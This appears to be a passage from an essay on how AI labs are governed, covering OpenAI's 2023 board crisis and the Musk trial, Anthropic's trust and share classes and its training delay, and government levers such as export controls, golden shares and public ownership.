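Musk's lawyer also played a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* that Altman, questioned by his own side's lawyer, added that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Both statements are true, because every step needed the directors' signatures, but by the end they had hardly any choice about signing.

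Musk lost on 18 May 2026. After two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, and the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board. According to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

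### Did the board lack power or waste it?

Many critics of the board think it had enough power and used it badly. The directors didn't warn their largest investor, had no chief executive lined up who would stand by the decision, and never gave the staff a reason they could check. These mistakes explain a lot of what went wrong. Employees heard that their leader had gone, and nobody would tell them why, just before many of them expected to sell shares. They might have signed the same letter at a company with no safety mission.

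Rajan and Zingales would probably say that OpenAI's board made its mistake years earlier. They argue that Saatchi's directors should have built up power long before they needed it, by getting involved in details such as who reported to whom and who saw which clients. OpenAI's board could similarly have had safety staff report to it directly, got to know the senior researchers and agreed with Microsoft on what would happen if the chief executive left.

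But bad preparation doesn't explain why the two executives who knew the complaints best ended up wanting Altman back. Sutskever had written the 52 pages himself, and Murati had caught what she took to be a false statement about a safety review, so neither needed more evidence. They changed sides, or hesitated, because they thought the company would collapse, and a better press release wouldn't have removed that danger.

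The secrecy was also partly a response to Altman's influence. If the directors had consulted widely, he could have started organising investors and staff before the vote. He did organise quickly once he knew. McCauley said the directors heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors' silence after the announcement is harder to excuse, because they no longer needed to surprise him. They may have been protecting people who had complained to them, since Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation. If a board has to win over the top managers, the leading researchers and Microsoft before it can dismiss anyone, it already shares the decision with them.

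Another objection, and a more important one for safety conduct, is that the directors never presented the dismissal as a safety decision, so the staff never defied one. Employees would have given up much less by delaying a model for two months than by losing Altman, and they would have known the reason for the delay. Some who signed the letter might have gladly obeyed an order to delay. The board's failure to make one dismissal last is only weak evidence that it couldn't have stopped a release.

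Still, the two kinds of decision are connected. A board that orders a delay depends on the chief executive to carry it out and to report honestly on the tests. If he doesn't, its main remedy is to dismiss him. Altman allegedly released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that it needed none. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, said that a board could not accept such conduct if the allegation was true, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also said that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman and nearly lost the company as a result. A chief executive who has survived one dismissal has less reason to fear another, so the board's smaller orders probably lost some force too.

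The staff won with Microsoft's help. Their letter was frightening because Microsoft had jobs and computers ready for them, and it's hard to know how many of the 745 would have left otherwise. Signing carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and the board gave in before anyone had to follow through.

Even then, the people who prevailed wanted Altman back, and they didn't necessarily want more caution. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the risks of very capable AI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Their members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw no way to continue the work she wanted to do and left.

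Her departure did not bring the teams back, just as resignations at Google did not end its Pentagon contract. Rajan and Zingales's theory helps explain the difference. A firm that innovates quickly can lose a few specialists without much harm if most of its skilled staff remain, because what the specialists know soon goes out of date. A threat to leave works when the people making it are most of the staff or can take most of the staff with them. Altman could do that in November 2023, but a safety researcher objecting to a release on her own almost certainly could not.

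## The view that special voting rights decide: Anthropic

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees choose four of the company's seven directors but have no financial stake in it. Anthropic is probably the best test of whether control can be separated from ownership and given to people picked for a purpose. Its founders wanted the arrangement, asked law professors to look for ways around it, and kept it when they sold shares to the public in November 2026.

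### The case for a shareholder with no money at stake

The designers began by asking who can hold directors to account. In ordinary company law only stockholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock as well. Anthropic argued in its announcement that these powers and incentives push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. That does little harm when everyone a company affects can bargain with it, as customers, workers and suppliers can. But people who live near a polluting factory have no contract with its owner, so they can't charge for the damage. Economists call such harms externalities. Anthropic expected AI to create enormous ones, including "fundamental threats to humanity", before laws addressed them.

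Becoming a public benefit corporation solves only part of this problem, because the public still has no vote on the directors. The designers therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", with votes and a legal duty to use them for the company's public purpose. A director who owes her seat to the trustees should weigh a dangerous release differently, even if they never mention it to her.

Anthropic didn't expect the trust's special voting rights to matter often. It thought that safety and commercial success usually go together, and that the trust would stay out of ordinary business decisions. It had extreme events in mind. For example, the trust could make sure that executives have good reason to test models for catastrophic risks, or to protect the models from theft by foreign governments, when the executives might otherwise care most about being first to market.

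DeepMind's founders never got anything as strong as the trust's power, which is part of Anthropic's charter and comes with a share that isn't for sale. An investor could buy every Anthropic share on the stock market without gaining a vote on the trust's four seats.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic set out the full arrangement in its S-1, the registration document it filed on 26 October 2026. The company has five classes of common stock, and three of them earn their holders nothing.

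| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | A full share of the company's value |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | Nothing |
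| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including the other three directors | Nothing |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | Nothing |

Class F is more powerful than the ten-vote shares that founders usually keep. It always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, while a founder with ten-vote shares loses voting power by selling shares or when the company issues more stock. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that the 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into a charitable fund are about 5 percent of the company. That implies the company has about 17 billion shares, so the seven founders own roughly a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If they all do, they'll own about 2 percent of the company's value but still have a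 majority of the general vote. With ten-vote shares, 2 percent of a company would carry only about 17 percent of the votes.

Even before the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei owned only about 2 percent of Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes this as one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder taking a company public while running it.

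Seven founders jointly control the Class F share: Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Any four can decide how to vote it. If they can't form a majority, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60 percent of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass. Public shareholders are therefore most likely to decide a vote when the founders are too divided to form a majority.

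Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though the company had warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, puts the proceeds at $81 billion, the most any company has raised by going public. According to Zinner, the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price of $83. So investors will at least pay for a stake in an AI lab without getting control of it, though they may be less patient when the price falls.

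### What the trustees can do

The trust has five seats. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had just joined. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left it to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

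Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, but don't have to follow their advice.

The trustees' main power is over who sits on the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy in the S-1. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, is therefore misleading when it describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees also have a right to advance notice of some major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the listing included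 among these handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to persuade the directors they chose, who can then try to stop the action.

Much else depends on the trust agreement. When loops wrote in early October, Anthropic hadn't published it or a separate voting agreement that loops thinks might restrict whom the trust can appoint. The best public account of the trust agreement comes from three lawyers who helped draft it, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023. Trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for instance, to protect confidential customer information or when a request would cost far more than it could be worth. This is a generous right, but trustees have to know what to ask for, which OpenAI's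 directors had trouble with.

The trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve a goal and has no beneficiaries who could complain if the trustees neglected them. The lawyers say the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough, but they mention no such right for the public. If the trustees became careless about safety, the people best placed to sue them would be the managers they were supposed to watch and investors who might profit from the carelessness.

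### The seventh seat

The trust doesn't have a completely free choice of all four directors, because one of them is a "designated" director. When the trust nominates someone to that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the change and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article.

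That exception matters a great deal because the founders' vote fills three seats and the trust can fill only three without anyone's consent. If the trust and the committee disagree about the seventh seat, the staff decide whether the trust gets its majority. Mowshowitz had this kind of alliance in mind when he concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. Anthropic's staff have a formal vote, but on a much narrower question than the one at OpenAI in 2023, when staff forced their board to back down without a vote.

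Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts a "controlled company", one where a single holder chooses most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to join the committee that can challenge the trust.

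The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The founders can also choose to give it up ten years after the listing. Until then, the remaining founders keep all of the group's power, so if only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1 percent of the vote.

Afterwards, Class A holders would control the general vote. They couldn't replace the board quickly, because directors would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups. The trust would continue until holders of 85 percent of the common stock voted to end it, or until the trustees stepped down with the board's approval. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose even if the trust's share passed to someone not committed to Anthropic's mission.

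### Three disputes

*The board divides over delaying a model.* Suppose Anthropic's safety staff want three more months to test a model. The board had six directors in late October, because Jay Kreps had left one of the trust's seats in May and the trust hadn't replaced him. Suppose the trust's three directors (Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis) vote to delay, while Dario and Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi vote to release. Under the charter before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If Anthropic kept that rule, Dario Amodei would break the tie and the model would be released.

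The trust could fill the empty seat and win by four votes to three. But it would need to find a candidate, and if this was the designated seat, it might also have to win a staff vote. That could easily take weeks, whereas a company can release a finished model in a day. The same tie-break would help safety if Amodei were the one who wanted to wait. (There's no evidence that these six people would actually vote this way.)

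The decision to release a powerful but dangerous model might never reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, looked for a rule about who has the final say. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he hadn't seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release. Both could be right if officers have the power to pause a release but no duty to ask the board before going ahead with one.

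Suppose the trustees decide that one of their directors always sides with management, and the nominating committee objects to removing him. If he has one of the three ordinary trust seats, the committee can't stop them. If he is the designated director, they can still remove him on their own by alleging misconduct, though they would presumably need some evidence. If they don't allege misconduct, the committee can call a staff vote.

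The employees would probably know Daniela Amodei much better than they know the trustees, and many would own stock, so management would start with a large advantage. Management could still lose if the staff thought the founders had become reckless, and that vote would strengthen the trust's position much more than a legal right alone could. If the trust lost, the director would keep his seat, but the trustees could replace their other three directors with tougher people, which would give them a determined minority on the board but no reliable majority.

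After a bad year, some outside shareholders might want Anthropic to drop its public purpose and become an ordinary company whose directors can concentrate on returns. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the board has to propose a change to the charter before stockholders can approve it, so these investors would first have to convince directors whom the trust and the founders chose. Even if the board agreed, all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9 percent of the vote, so the founders could block the change by themselves.

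The investors would have a better chance if the founders were deadlocked, since a majority of Class A votes would then be enough. Even after the founders' share was gone, they would still face a board with a majority from the trust. They would need 85 percent to remove the trust, so anyone with a little over 15 percent could stop them.

The structure protects Anthropic's stated purpose very well from outside investors, but much less well from a chief executive who sincerely believes that releasing a risky model serves that purpose.

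### Too weak or too hard to remove?

The trust's record gives critics some good arguments. It was due to choose three of five directors by November 2024. It didn't have a majority until April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan to what was by then a seven-member board, and it lost that majority when Kreps left the following month. By leaving seats empty for so long, the trust has made little use of its right to fill them, though it is hard to find good directors without conflicts of interest because so many companies in the industry compete with Anthropic or sell to it.

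Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI systems under human control. He later left, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. None of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety, and neither had Narasimhan or Liddell, who made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the S-1.

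In the trust's defence, its members choose directors and don't have to judge models themselves. Bernanke ran a central bank through a financial crisis, and Narasimhan's company can't sell a drug until regulators have examined the evidence. That experience may be more useful in an emergency than a publication record in machine learning. The trustees can also use their right to information and resources to get expert help. But they could still end up like the uninformed superiors Aghion and Tirole describe, and if they picked directors who know little about AI, the board would have the same problem.

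The trustees' independence is another worry. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders helped select the first trustees, which might preserve the mission or cast doubt on their independence. Cuéllar's move adds to that doubt because, although trustees can't own a stake in Anthropic, one who hopes for a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Nobody has shown that this affected anything Cuéllar did.

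The law scholar Jesse Fried has nearly the opposite complaint about boards that guard a mission. He told Fortune (2026) that the independent board Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's was "an ill-considered arrangement". He said its members could damage Unilever as much as they liked and Unilever couldn't easily remove them. State pension funds sold almost $1 billion of their Unilever holdings in the dispute. Fried saw the same flaw at OpenAI before its reorganisation.

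Anthropic's designers seem to have worried about this too. Trustees need re-election every year, stockholders can go to court to enforce the trust, and from the beginning a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority grew over time because the designers wanted freedom to fix early mistakes and a firmer commitment later, when the models would be more dangerous. These provisions are sensible if the trustees are foolish, but they are also why other critics call the trust weak, since each gives someone else a way around it.

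Frazier still considers the trust one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it wasn't ready to offer the trust as an example for others to copy.

### The training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which called for the whole industry to slow down. He announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

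Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make later models more capable.

It isn't clear who made the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full, and in it Amodei writes only "We recently decided", which could mean the officers, the founders or the board. The trustees may have given advice, since Kahn reports that they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks. But a training schedule looks like the sort of management question over which the trust has no authority. Most likely, Amodei and his senior colleagues decided, and the directors knew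 and didn't object.

The founders' special share may not have existed yet, because Anthropic planned to issue it immediately before completing the sale of stock. By 19 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) had reported that the prospectus disclosed a delay of over a month in pretraining a new model, to guard against theft of its weights. If this was the November delay, Anthropic decided on it before the founders received their 50.1 percent and told investors about it before they bought. It may instead have been an earlier delay, which would make the November one a little less remarkable.

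The announcement was somewhat surprising after the S-1. Mowshowitz read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but wouldn't pace the frontier on its own, and that further steps had to apply to the whole industry. He also thought that Anthropic was playing down, for investors, how much it would sacrifice for safety. A six-week delay by Anthropic alone doesn't quite contradict the filing, because Amodei still rejected a unilateral halt, but it suggests that the company was willing to do more on its own than Mowshowitz had inferred.

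People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. His estimate is much shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic delayed one training run and kept doing research. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI progress, he expects it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

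Some readers doubted that it was a sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would be very risky, because an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes makes a real short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

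The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders will spend some time on safety, but very weak evidence that the trust has real control. Amodei wanted the delay, so nobody had to make him accept it. An ordinary company's chief executive could probably have done the same, since boards seldom overrule a six-week change to a technical schedule. Investors didn't seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the founders didn't need their votes to hold off angry shareholders.

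Those votes could matter much more if a delay made Anthropic miss a revenue target, which is the test Sharma wants investors to think about. Even then, the votes would protect a cautious decision only if the founders wanted to make it. The trust would prove useful if its directors wanted to hold back a model and the founders didn't, but there seems to be no public example of that.

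## The view that only government decides: states as regulators and as owners

In November 2026 Dario Amodei delayed one of Anthropic's training runs, but he ruled out halting alone and asked the whole industry to slow down. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, had already argued in The Economist in May 2024 that the pursuit of profit eventually overrides a lab's promises to govern itself. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) quotes them as saying that arrangements like OpenAI's would not suffice "even with every advantage". They wanted governments to write the rules independently of the leading labs.

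### Why a private owner might give way

OpenAI is a good test because its founders had tried to weaken the profit motive, mainly through nonprofit control and a cap on returns. If those measures weren't enough, a lab with ordinary shareholders will probably do worse.

Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, rejected this account, saying an outside law firm's review had found no safety concern that made it necessary to replace Altman. Their reply weakens the article as a story about safety, but it doesn't answer McCauley's complaint that the board couldn't trust what it was told. In her 2026 testimony, she called OpenAI's failures a reason for stronger government regulation. She said that leaving such decisions to one chief executive when the public good is at stake is "very suboptimal", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record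 under the microscope*.

Others have reached similar conclusions. OODA Loop reports that Toner called in a TED talk for outside auditors, so that labs "aren't just grading their own homework". Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants governments to regulate labs that way. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to protect the public from corporate AI but then gave in to the same market incentives.

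Competition can have this effect even on owners who care about safety. Suppose two labs can each release a model now or test it for three more months. Each owner values every delay, its own or its rival's, at $2 billion, but a lab that waits alone loses $3 billion of business to the other. If neither waits, both owners get zero. If only one waits, its owner gets minus $1 billion (2 − 3) and the rival's owner gets $5 billion (2 + 3). If both wait, each owner gets $4 billion (2 + 2). Releasing is worth $1 billion more than waiting whatever the rival does, so both labs release, and each owner ends up $4 billion worse off than if both had waited. Both owners should welcome a fine of more than $1 billion for releasing early, because it would lead both labs to wait.

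The result depends on how quickly customers switch. If a lab that waited alone lost less than $2 billion, its owner would choose to wait even without a law. Anthropic may have been in that position in November 2026, since its shares rose after it announced the delay.

Anthropic apparently saw things differently in February. Its main safety policy had promised not to train or deploy models until adequate safeguards were in place, but it dropped that promise on the 25th, according to Just Security. Its chief scientist explained that one lab's commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic's trust didn't yet have its majority on the board, so this isn't a fair test of the trust. But committed founders were running the company, and they gave almost the reason Toner and McCauley would have predicted.

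### Control without a single share

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence to export its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled the models for every customer, although the order covered only foreigners. Presumably Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which customers were foreign. The Commerce Department later allowed access for some trusted partners and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access the next day.

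No shareholder in Anthropic could have done this so quickly. Amazon and Google have no general vote, and the trust would have had to find directors willing to act, while Lutnick only had to send a letter. He didn't consult other departments through a formal review, and the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that the law didn't require one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. A request is weaker than an order, but a lab has good reason to agree after seeing the government withdraw a competitor's models.

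It's hard to say how much these interventions improved safety. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that officials worried military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. That danger is real, and Anthropic added safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The June order therefore probably did some good.

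But the order divided users by nationality, so it did not address dangerous use by Americans or models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had satisfied officials. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said they had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but a model could serve those interests without being safe. The request about GPT-5.6 is even harder to judge because the government has published little about how it tests models.

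The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a clearer case of a state using its power for an end other than safety. Anthropic had refused to accept every lawful use of Claude, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk, defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work but could still use it elsewhere. So the state was punishing a lab for restricting dangerous uses of its own product. The penalty was not a safety measure, though the Pentagon could argue that elected governments should decide which lawful weapons to use.

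Anthropic sued in March 2026, and Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation later that month. According to DW, she said the government was free not to buy Claude but seemed to be punishing Anthropic for criticising it. On 27 August she ruled the designation unlawful, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

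The victory was incomplete because the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a second law. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation, although it thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). After Lin's August ruling, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, confirmed that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

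### What a golden share adds

States can also act without owning anything. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made agreements with OpenAI about its reorganisation, California sued the company in November 2026, and the Dutch government intervened in the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. It isn't obvious why a government that can do all this as an outsider would want shares.

One reason governments own shares in companies is to get a veto or a seat on the board. A golden share is a special share that gives a government one or both. Britain used them in the 1980s to block unwanted takeovers of the state companies it was selling.

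In China, state-backed funds have bought stakes of about 1 percent in important subsidiaries of technology firms, along with the right to appoint a director. One fund bought such a stake in a subsidiary of the social network Weibo in 2020. Another bought one in 2021 in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and received one of three board seats.

One director out of three can be outvoted. But ByteDance also depends on licences from the state behind that director, and this regulatory power gives the other two a strong reason to listen. The state's share probably matters mostly because it lets officials hear about plans early and object before the company commits to them.

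The US government's golden share in US Steel gives it stronger formal powers. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought all of US Steel in June 2025, it had to give the government one share as a condition of approval. The share pays nothing, but it lets the president appoint a director and veto listed decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad or closing certain plants early.

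In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick told the chief executive the government would use its share to prevent this. US Steel reversed the decision. Nippon Steel owned all of US Steel's ordinary stock but could not make the plan go ahead.

The government's position at Intel is almost the opposite of its position at US Steel, where it has a good deal of control but no economic stake. In August 2025 it agreed to take roughly 10 percent of Intel for about $8.9 billion, most of it from grants it had already promised. It accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it has very little control over the chipmaker despite its valuable stake.

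A golden share in an AI lab could list safety decisions instead of factories. For example, the company might need government consent to release a model above a certain level of ability, or to weaken the security around its weights. But the drafters would have to predict which decisions will matter, and Demis Hassabis thought people usually get that wrong. Officials would also need to know that a decision was coming, and a lab can change how it tests a model without anyone outside noticing, which is hard to do when closing a steel plant.

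### Proposals for stakes in AI labs

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading labs, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was staying out of it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Altman was floating the idea that leading labs should each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. A 5 percent stake with ordinary votes would give the public some of the profits but almost no say over safety.

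A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and create a fund worth about $7 trillion. An independent commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

Half the stock would not by itself give the commission control of the three labs Trump named, because holders of special classes of shares choose most of the directors at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's owner, SpaceX. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, also proposes equal representation on each company's board, which is therefore the more important part of the plan. With half the seats, public directors could block a proposal but couldn't pass one. They could block only decisions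 that came before the board, and model releases often don't come before it.

The plan would also give the government a large financial interest in the labs' success. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that such a government would have reasons to make sure the companies never fail. A safety delay that cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 2 percent would cost the public $140 billion on paper. The labs may see this as an advantage. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, as well as against Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

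Supporters see public benefits that these critics miss. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that government stakes in major companies can produce "civic dividends". A director who answered to voters might also ask questions that investors wouldn't. These advantages depend much more on the board seats and who fills them than on the size of the stake.

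### Do publicly owned plants obey the law?

There is good evidence on how state owners behave in other industries. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares publicly and privately owned facilities that provide the same service under the same US laws. Its Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11 percent of the plants and about 18 percent of the hospitals. Its Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89 percent of the utilities.

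Public facilities may differ from private ones in ways other than ownership. A public hospital may serve a poorer area, for instance. Konisky and Teodoro therefore controlled for local income, poverty, unemployment and race, as well as year, state, past violations, and facility features such as size or water source.

| Outcome | Publicly owned, compared with similar private facilities |
|---|---|
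| Power plants and hospitals breaking air-pollution rules in a given year | About 9% more likely |
| The same facilities having "high-priority" violations | About 20% more likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | About 14% more |
| Failures by water utilities to test, report or inform the public | About 29% more |
| Fines for power plants and hospitals that broke the rules | About 20% less likely |

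The differences are modest in absolute terms. Only about 5 percent of the power plants and hospitals had high-priority violations in a typical year, so public ownership added roughly one percentage point. The air-pollution gap was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility, and the apparently softer formal enforcement against public water utilities could be due to chance. The gap in testing and reporting is the most relevant to AI because missed tests are mostly the fault of managers, while utilities can break health limits because their source water is bad.

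Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by what each side stands to lose. A private firm can often pass the cost of new equipment on to customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise money. Public bodies are also harder to punish, because a fine on a city's water utility falls on the people the regulator is meant to protect, and the regulator can't realistically close the utility. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress.

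Suppose a plant can either spend $1.1 million on equipment to obey the law or risk a $5 million fine. If a private owner has a 25 percent chance of paying the fine, its expected cost is $1.25 million, so it buys the equipment. If a public owner facing the same law and fine is a fifth less likely to pay, its chance is 20 percent and its expected cost is $1 million, so it takes the risk.

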